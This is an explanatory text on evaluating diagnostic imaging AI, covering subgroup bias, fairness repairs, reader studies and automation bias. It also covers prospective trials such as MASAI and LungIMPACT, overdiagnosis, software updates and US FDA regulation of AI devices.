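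As with scanner traces, information about race can be available to a model without the model using it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and measured how well a simple classifier could predict age, race or sex from each model's internal features. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between patient groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task and 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs. This is consistent with the models using demographic traits as shortcuts, but a correlation across models can't prove that they do.

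Foundation models trained on images and their reports can also underdiagnose some groups more than others, even though nobody gives them disease labels that could be biased. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. On 480 X-rays, a classifier trained on CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than guessing. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero underdiagnosed women, younger adults and Black patients more often than others. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

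They also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that had expert labels. The model matched or beat the radiologists on accuracy for three findings, but its gaps between patient groups were larger than theirs. Because experts labelled these images, errors by a labelling program can't explain the gaps, which answers part of the objection to the 2021 audit.

However, the statistics are much weaker than they look. Black patients make up about 5% of the full CheXpert collection. If their share of the 666 images was similar, the comparison by race depended on about 36 X-rays from Black patients, with even fewer showing any particular finding. On a Spanish collection, the paper reports a 24.1-point gap between the sexes for multiple nodules, with an interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, based on 102 images. With roughly 50 images of each sex, the interval would normally extend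 about 15 to 20 points either side of the estimate. The study is good evidence that subgroup gaps remain when a model does without disease labels, but it does not reliably show how large each gap is.

### Levelling down or raising the worst-served group

There are two ways to equalize sensitivity between the older and younger patients in the table above. The first is to stop flagging 40 of the 100 high-scoring older patients, chosen at random. Sensitivity for older patients then falls to 50%, the same as for younger patients. The model misses another 20 bleeds, and no younger patient benefits. Philosophers and fairness researchers call this levelling down.

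The second option is to flag more younger patients. The ten missed bleeds are scattered among 1,000 people with the same 1% score, so raising sensitivity to 83% means flagging about 667 of them. This would find about 7 more bleeds and add about 660 false alerts. That is 99 false alerts for each additional bleed found, so a hospital that considers a missed bleed as bad as 19 false alerts should not make this change.

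Methods that make groups more equal during training can also do so by making performance worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods that add a penalty to the loss when scores differ between groups. As they increased the penalty, the groups' error rates became equal, but no performance measure improved for any group, except where sensitivity rose at the expense of specificity or the reverse. At high penalties, AUC and calibration became much worse. They also tested three methods designed to improve performance for the worst-served group. None beat the simple approach of repeating images from smaller groups until all groups were the same size in training.

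They see practical advantages in the worst-group definition. If a model works well for its worst-served group, developers can equalise error rates by making it worse for everyone else. Starting with equal error rates and improving results for the worst-served group is much harder. But the definition depends on choosing the right measure of error. If it counted only sensitivity, it would favour the option with the 660 false alerts. The worst-served group may also be harder to diagnose, as with elderly patients who have several diseases, so effort spent there could achieve less than the same effort elsewhere.

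A reasonable rule is to reject any repair that helps nobody, and otherwise to weigh how many more bleeds it finds in the worst-served group against the harm to the other groups. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend models in which no group could do better without another doing worse. They also think that some gaps do not need correcting. That seems right when the gap reflects a harder task and every available repair would lower performance for other groups without helping the worst-served one, but a hospital should still tell its radiologists about the gap so they can take extra care with that group's scans.

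### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A hospital could also keep the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration, but it narrowed the gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28. Bernhardt and colleagues list threshold adjustment among the legitimate ways to allow for differences in prevalence.

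Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give several arguments against setting a separate threshold for each group. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and people describe their own race inconsistently. Small groups provide too few cases to set a threshold accurately. Each added trait multiplies the number of thresholds. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups need 60, and if the example hospital's 200 bleeds were spread evenly, each threshold would be based on about three bleeds. Matching both sensitivity and false-alert rates across groups may require random decisions that deliberately make the results worse for one group.

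Using different risk thresholds for different groups is also objectionable in principle, even when the data are plentiful. The threshold reflects how many false alerts a hospital will accept to avoid missing one bleed. If a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old each have a 4% risk of bleeding, and the hospital flags only the 30-year-old, it is treating a missed bleed as worse in the younger patient. Zhang and colleagues favour accurate risk estimates and the same risk threshold for everyone.

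This argument depends on the scores meaning the same thing in each group. If a score of 4% corresponds to a true risk of 4% in men and 8% in women, a common threshold already treats the sexes differently. Lowering the women's threshold or recalibrating their scores would restore equal treatment. Separate thresholds are therefore easier to defend as a correction for a calibration error that the hospital has measured on enough patients than as a way to make the sensitivities match.

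### Repairs that fail at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues got better results from repair methods than the 2022 experiments did, at least on the data used for development. The rate at which standard models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some repair methods closed this gap with little change in overall AUC. But on the "no finding" task, smaller gaps in error rates came with larger gaps in calibration, as the conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration would suggest.

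The team then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient trait, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be among the least fair elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, it was 0.98.

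In one example, a model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points. An audit at Stanford could not have found this gap, because it came from a distribution shift that affected women more.

Developers who can't test their models on outside data can choose the one whose features reveal the least about patients' demographic traits. In 42 comparisons using outside data, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that this led to smaller performance gaps between groups, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. The rule may be wrong when a trait affects the disease itself, as sex does for breast cancer. A hospital that buys the model can check it more directly by repeating the audit on its own patients.

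## Testing the model with clinicians and in prospective trials

All the tests so far measure the model working alone, but in the example hospital a radiologist reads every head CT. Patients' care depends on which bleeds the radiologist finds and how soon, and the model's sensitivity alone doesn't determine either.

Suppose the radiologists find 185 of the 200 bleeds without the model: 171 of the 180 that it would flag and 14 of the 20 that it would miss. With the model's output, they find 177 of the flagged bleeds, which is six more. But they now look less carefully at unflagged scans and find only 8 of the 20 bleeds that the model misses, so the total is still 185. (British mammogram readers showed a drop of this size in an experiment described below.) A less sensitive model might help more if it missed only large bleeds that no radiologist would overlook.

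### From stored scans to a randomised trial

Developers usually test a model with clinicians in stages, each more expensive or riskier than the last.

| Study | What happens | What it can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-reader multi-case study | Several radiologists read stored scans with and without the model | Whether seeing the output changes their accuracy | Radiologists' time |
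| Silent mode | The model runs on live patients, but clinicians don't see its output | Whether it works on current scans and returns results in time | Installation, and experts to label scans |
| Early live evaluation | A few clinicians use the output in real care | How they use it and what goes wrong | Close supervision, and some risk to patients |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get care with the model | Whether that care is better or worse | Often years of work and thousands of patients |

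Two reporting guidelines cover the later stages. DECIDE-AI is for early live evaluations and covers the setting, users, workflow, clinicians' interactions with the system and any safety problems, according to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. The cardiology paper *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what trial reports should specify under CONSORT-AI, including the inputs the model needs, how staff handle its errors and how the maker updates it.

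Experiments with clinicians and prospective trials require very different resources. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid companies between $7.50 and $13 for each chest X-ray a radiologist read. At those rates, the roughly 13,000 paid readings would have cost between $98,000 and $170,000, plus bonuses for accuracy. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening took almost five years from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its main result in January 2026.

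### How a reader study works

A reader study needs many readers as well as many scans, because radiologists differ a great deal. If ten radiologists each read the same 60 scans, the study has 600 readings but only ten readers and 60 patients. Treating the 600 readings as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

Most reader studies use a crossover design, in which every radiologist reads the same scans with and without the model. Each radiologist is compared with themselves, so the study needs fewer of them. Radiologists may remember the scans, so the team leaves a gap, called a washout, between the two readings. Agarwal and colleagues used a washout of at least two weeks in one part of their experiment and checked that it was long enough. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier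 session.

Half the readers should start with the model and half without it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists got faster, but not more accurate, as they got used to the software. If everyone had read without AI first, practice alone would have made the AI appear to save time.

Nearly all reader studies use enriched sets, which contain a higher share of disease than readers see in practice, and this can change how they read. For example, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer, whereas German screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer. Readers who expect cancer in half the mammograms probably search harder than they would in routine screening.

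Radiologists may also behave differently because they know that no patient depends on their answer, which is known as the laboratory effect. This could explain a pattern described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging. In reader studies of ordinary mammograms, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87, against 0.81 for radiologists, but the two performed about equally well when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in routine screening. The choice of cases could also explain the difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at work, so the effect isn't inevitable.

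### Radiologists who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings. The radiologists saw grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

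| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many the radiologists would have graded correctly with no suggestion. A wrong grade also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Still, even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

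In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial product. For the 14 cancers that the product had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when the readers used the product.

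For the 14 healthy women whom the product had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The reason is unclear. Everyone read without AI first, so practice may have helped, although it can't explain why sensitivity fell. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise makers to concentrate on avoiding misses, because readers can dismiss false prompts. However, reading took a median of 34 seconds with four or more prompts on the images, compared with 25 seconds with none.

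The researchers had deliberately included many of the product's errors in the test set, so it missed 35% of the cancers there. If a product misses 10% of cancers in practice, a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by about 3 points, and better results on the other 90% could offset that loss. Reader studies should therefore report results separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, so that a hospital can reweight the results to match the model's error rates there.

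*AI can mislead radiologists*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes a study in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms after researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. A summary of the study, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, reports automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases, and in about 17% when the radiologists also saw a heatmap. The heatmap may not explain the drop, because the radiologists always read with it last, when they were seeing each case for the third time.

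Wrong advice can also affect treatment without changing how a doctor reads the image, and a study that scores only the readings would miss this effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested doctors training in radiology. In 19.4% of the cases where they graded the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to match the estimate.

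### Radiologists who ignore good advice

In a study first circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining each radiologist's estimate with the AI's gave an AUC of 0.88, so both contained useful information. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

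The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own impression even though both came from the same X-ray. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by four. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its alert adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%.

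Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. This goes further than their evidence supports. The experiment used an academic model from 2019 and five specialists' opinions as the reference standard, and its main results cover only two broad findings. The radiologists also received only a short introduction to the AI. Better training might reduce both mistakes, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this would make assistance worthwhile for many more patients.

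In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, conducted during real screening, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel of radiologists discussed every case that any of the three flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's decisions.

| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Recalled for more tests | Cancers found |
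|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |

The panel recalled women whom only the AI had flagged a third as often as women in the other group. Of the women recalled, 22% had cancer in the AI group and 3.4% in the other. Those percentages exaggerate the AI's advantage, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. The number of cancers found per woman flagged is a fairer measure, and it was twice as high in the AI group.

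The panel may therefore have dismissed real cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also raised the possibility that the signs in these mammograms were harder for a radiologist to see. Follow-up of the women who were not recalled should show how many cancers the panel missed.

Doctors in other fields also reject correct AI suggestions. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors looked for abnormal tissue in the oesophagus with the help of AI. They disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. In about 8%, they changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one after a correct suggestion.

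### Silent mode and early live use

In silent mode, the model processes each new scan as it arrives and stores the result where clinicians can't see it. For the bleed detector, the team would record the score, when the score arrived, when a radiologist opened the scan, and any scan the software failed to process. If radiologists typically open an emergency scan within 10 minutes and the score takes 15, the alert will usually come too late to help, however accurate it is. The team also has to decide beforehand who will check scans where the hidden result and the radiologist's report disagree, because some of those patients may have an untreated bleed.

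A silent run, in which a model reads new cases without affecting patients' care, can reveal problems that tests on archived scans don't. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes Google's mammography system, which had higher sensitivity than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

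Hospitals in Greater Manchester used silent mode to configure a product before anyone relied on it. The software could report 124 abnormalities on a chest X-ray, and the hospitals needed rules for which ones should move a patient up the queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* compared how common each abnormality was in 1,282 patients with lung cancer and in 13,802 consecutive patients referred by family doctors. The best set of rules had a sensitivity of 95.9% and an estimated specificity of 79.1%. Sensitivity would probably be lower in routine use, because the study included only cancers that were visible on the X-ray.

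Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on guidance for silent trials, would like these trials to be mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Silent trials are a cheaper safeguard than randomised trials. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that they can't directly show that a model saves time or changes clinical decisions, because nobody sees the output.

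Early live evaluation is the first chance to see that happen. A hospital could give the bleed detector to four radiologists for a month and have a colleague reread every unflagged scan the next day. About 17 bleeds in a month would be far too few to measure sensitivity, but the trial could show that radiologists turn the alerts off at night or stop looking at the rest of the brain once they have confirmed a flagged bleed.

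### The MASAI trial

MASAI, an important randomised trial, compared two ways of reading mammograms in Swedish breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists locate suspicious areas.

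*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the main results of the trial, which randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of them. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

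| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. The panel's paper also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

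The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative screen. MASAI also counted those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The number of cancers found at screening is a poorer endpoint because any programme can raise it by recalling more women, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, by contrast, did come to light between screens, and *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that they tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. If AI-supported screening finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

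The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.65 to 1.18, which ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, the weaker claim that the AI isn't much worse. Because the AI saves so much reading, a programme might want it even if it were no better at preventing interval cancers. The researchers defined "much worse" in advance as a rate at least 20% higher, or a ratio of 1.20. The top of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just below that, so the AI passed. The trial doesn't rule out a 15% increase, so the result offers no reassurance to anyone who would find that unacceptable.

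A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. This estimate uses the sample-size formula from the subgroup audit.

MASAI tested one software product in one country's screening programme. In its control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, so the results don't directly apply to countries where only one does. It also has no results on deaths. Interval cancers are a better guide to deaths than the number of cancers found, but a difference of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women would have a small effect on mortality even if it were real.

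### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. She goes through treatment without benefiting from it. A biopsy cannot show whether an individual woman's cancer was overdiagnosed.

In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. The remaining difference of about 1.2 per 1,000 could reflect cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, overdiagnosis, or partly chance. The sensitivity figures don't help distinguish between these explanations, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%, even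 if every one of them was harmless.

The European panel thinks the extra cancers represent a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence against the worst case, that most were DCIS, an early form confined to the milk ducts that often never spreads. It isn't proof, because some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter. Later screening rounds would give better evidence. If the control group then has about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 than the AI group, the AI had found them early. If the control group's total stays lower, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

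Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. DCIS accounted for 0.6 of that increase, rising from 0.8 to 1.4. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. They say that only longer follow-up will show how much of the overall increase is overdiagnosis.

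### What randomisation would have added to PRAIM

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. The software labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The AI group therefore contained more of the examinations unlikely to show cancer, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

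They corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to have been in either group, given which radiologists read them and what the AI predicted. The correction made a large difference.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

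Radiologists using AI recalled 16% more women in the raw figures but slightly fewer after adjustment. The adjustment may well be right, because several other methods gave similar results and it found almost no effect when tested on a made-up intervention. But the claim that AI found more cancers without increasing recalls depends on the statistical model, whereas MASAI used randomization to make its groups comparable. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

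PRAIM still provides evidence that MASAI can't, because it involved 119 radiologists and equipment from five manufacturers. It also tested a sensible way to limit automation bias. Radiologists first read each mammogram without a prompt. If they judged it clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, they received an alert to look again. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 such alerts, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 cases had cancer. The alerts help catch cancers that radiologists miss, but the software's "normal" label was visible from the start and could still have encouraged radiologists to skim.

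### A faster report that didn't speed up diagnosis

Like the bleed detector, the AI tested in a British lung cancer trial was a triage tool, but the trial had a null result. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report on the trial, LungIMPACT, which analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five hospital trusts. AI read all of them, but it moved suspicious ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days. Randomising individual patients would have distorted the comparison, because moving one patient up the queue delays others.

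| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients then waited weeks for a CT scan. The stage of cancer at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. In the announcement by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza said the bottleneck was everything that happens after the reporting. Under national guidance, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 did. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read the X-ray immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

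The null result is firm for CT scans, where the confidence interval allows a reduction of at most 7%. It is less firm for diagnosis, since only 558 patients had lung cancer and the interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower.

The trial also suggests that the software would be better used to flag possible abnormalities missing from radiologists' reports. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist's report had not. Those 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found an abnormality. Following up on disagreements would take a lot of work, though, because the AI and the report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays. Experts found nothing that needed action in most of the disagreements they reviewed.

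A brain haemorrhage can kill within hours, so a faster report could matter more for the bleed detector than it did in LungIMPACT. But if patients at the example hospital wait two hours for a neurosurgeon after the report, getting it ten minutes sooner may change little. A trial of the detector should measure time to treatment and patient outcomes as well as time to report.

Null results like this are unusual in published trials. Han, Acosta and colleagues' *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024) found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported a positive primary result. Researchers may be testing only the most promising systems, choosing endpoints that are easy to improve, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Most products have not reached this stage. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of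 AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 US-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI for years may become worse at reading images without it. This loss of skill differs from automation bias, which affects a decision while the AI's output is on the screen. Loss of skill would persist when the software was off, such as during a network failure, and would make radiologists less able to notice the model's mistakes.

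Crossover studies can't detect whether using AI changes how well radiologists read scans without it, because their readers use the AI for a few sessions at most. MASAI can't show this either, because it compared groups of women. A hospital could test for it by having its radiologists read 100 old scans before the AI is installed and another 100 of equal difficulty a year later, both times without AI. Radiologists at a hospital without the software would do the same, to show how much skills change with practice and staff turnover alone.

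Doctors in training are a separate concern because they may never acquire the skill. In an editorial on the British eye-tracking study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing them. The least experienced readers were also the most easily misled in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether every update needs a new trial

Software changes much faster than trials can evaluate it. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, so the results come from a series of models. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and by the time its main results appeared, researchers in Norway could already compare that version with version 2.1.

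They ran both versions on past mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening the top score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rules, more of those cancers would get a second reader. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. The update was better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they missed, so it gives little reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

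Repeating a five-year trial for every version is impossible, and trying to would keep patients on older software. For most updates, comparing the old and new versions on the same stored scans and then doing a short silent run is probably enough, though regulators have their own rules for planned updates. A new study with clinicians is needed when an update changes what they see, what they do with it or how much they trust it.

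An improvement can have that effect too. Suppose an update to the bleed detector keeps sensitivity at 90% but raises specificity from 95% to 98%. False alerts drop from 490 to 196, and the positive predictive value rises from 27% to 48%. A test on stored scans would show a clear gain, with the same 20 bleeds missed. But radiologists who find that nearly half of all alerts are right may trust the software more and look less carefully at the scans it doesn't flag. A hospital could only find out by testing its radiologists with the new version.

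## What regulators require before and after sale

The maker of the bleed detector needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and may need permission again for an update that raises its specificity to 98%. Regulators see test results that hospitals rarely see, but many buyers overestimate what permission to sell means.

### Routes to the US market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, defined in a Federal Register notice (2025). Class I devices only have to follow general rules, such as registering the product and reporting injuries. Class II devices also have to meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III covers devices that sustain life, are important in preventing ill health or carry an unreasonable risk of injury, when the FDA doesn't know enough to write controls that would make them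 safe.

| Route to market | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II devices that resemble one already sold | The device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General or special controls can manage the risks |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

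The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices as of June 2026. Most are class II devices that reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

To judge substantial equivalence, the FDA compares a device with an earlier product, called the predicate, in intended use, technology and performance. The maker of the bleed detector would probably choose a haemorrhage triage product that hospitals already use. Clearance would then mean that the FDA considers the detector about as safe and effective as that product for the same job. The maker doesn't normally have to show that patients with bleeding fare better, so clearance wouldn't establish that they do. The predicate doesn't have to use AI, provided the new device doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

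When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type with its own controls, and later products can use the 510(k) route. The FDA may publish the formal order years later. On 30 November 2026, it published special controls for software that analyses images from swallowed camera capsules, almost three years after it first put that software in class II, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The controls address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks.

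### Evidence in an imaging submission

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives the most detailed official advice on what an AI submission should contain. It isn't binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

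Under the draft, makers submit loss curves as part of the description of how they trained the model. The evidence that the product works goes in a separate section on performance validation, for which the FDA recommends that makers:

- keep the test data away from the developers, and generally take it from sites that supplied no development data;
- consider using at least three clinical sites in different parts of the US;
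- describe the experts who set the reference standard, what they could see and how much they disagreed;
- fix the success criteria, the sample size and the statistical methods in advance;
- record which version they tested and how it differs from the version they will sell.

Three sites are much better than one, but they can't represent every hospital that might buy the product. The haemorrhage model tested at Emory, for example, was less sensitive there than in its clearance data.

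The type of study depends on what the software does. For software that helps radiologists reach a diagnosis, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how radiologists perform with and without the software. For triage software, makers usually rely on a standalone test, in which no radiologist sees the output. A submission for the bleed detector would therefore contain little evidence on whether radiologists look less carefully at unflagged scans.

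The draft also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, hospital and scanner. A maker needs enough patients for statistically sound results only in groups about which it makes a specific performance claim. For other groups, the FDA asks for reasonable numbers. A maker could therefore follow the draft with only 20 bleeds from one of those groups in its test set, too few to tell whether the software misses three in ten bleeds in those patients.

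Makers should also describe how uncertain the outputs are. The draft covers how makers chose the threshold and whether they calibrated the scores. Where feasible, makers should test repeatability and reproducibility, meaning how much the output varies across repeated measurements under the same or different conditions.

Finally, the draft includes an example model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations, and shows how to include one in a 510(k) summary. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association, 510(k) summaries are the main public source of information about a product. With a model card for the Emory product, outsiders might have been able to check whether its maker trained it mostly on acute emergency cases, as suspected.

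### Duties after clearance

Once a product is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. This reporting works better for a pump that stops than for a model that misses a bleed. When the model misses one, the scan stays in the normal queue, and perhaps nobody will connect the patient's delay with the software. The Radiological Society of North America warns in a letter to the FDA that failures of radiology AI may be silent (RSNA, 2026).

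A maker could find such failures by monitoring performance. The draft guidance describes a monitoring plan that tracks changes in patients, disease prevalence, image data and users' behaviour, and explains how the maker will correct problems and inform users. But the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the special controls for that type of device include one. It may require one for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval. Most imaging AI reaches the market through 510(k), so the FDA usually clears it without reviewing how the maker will monitor it.

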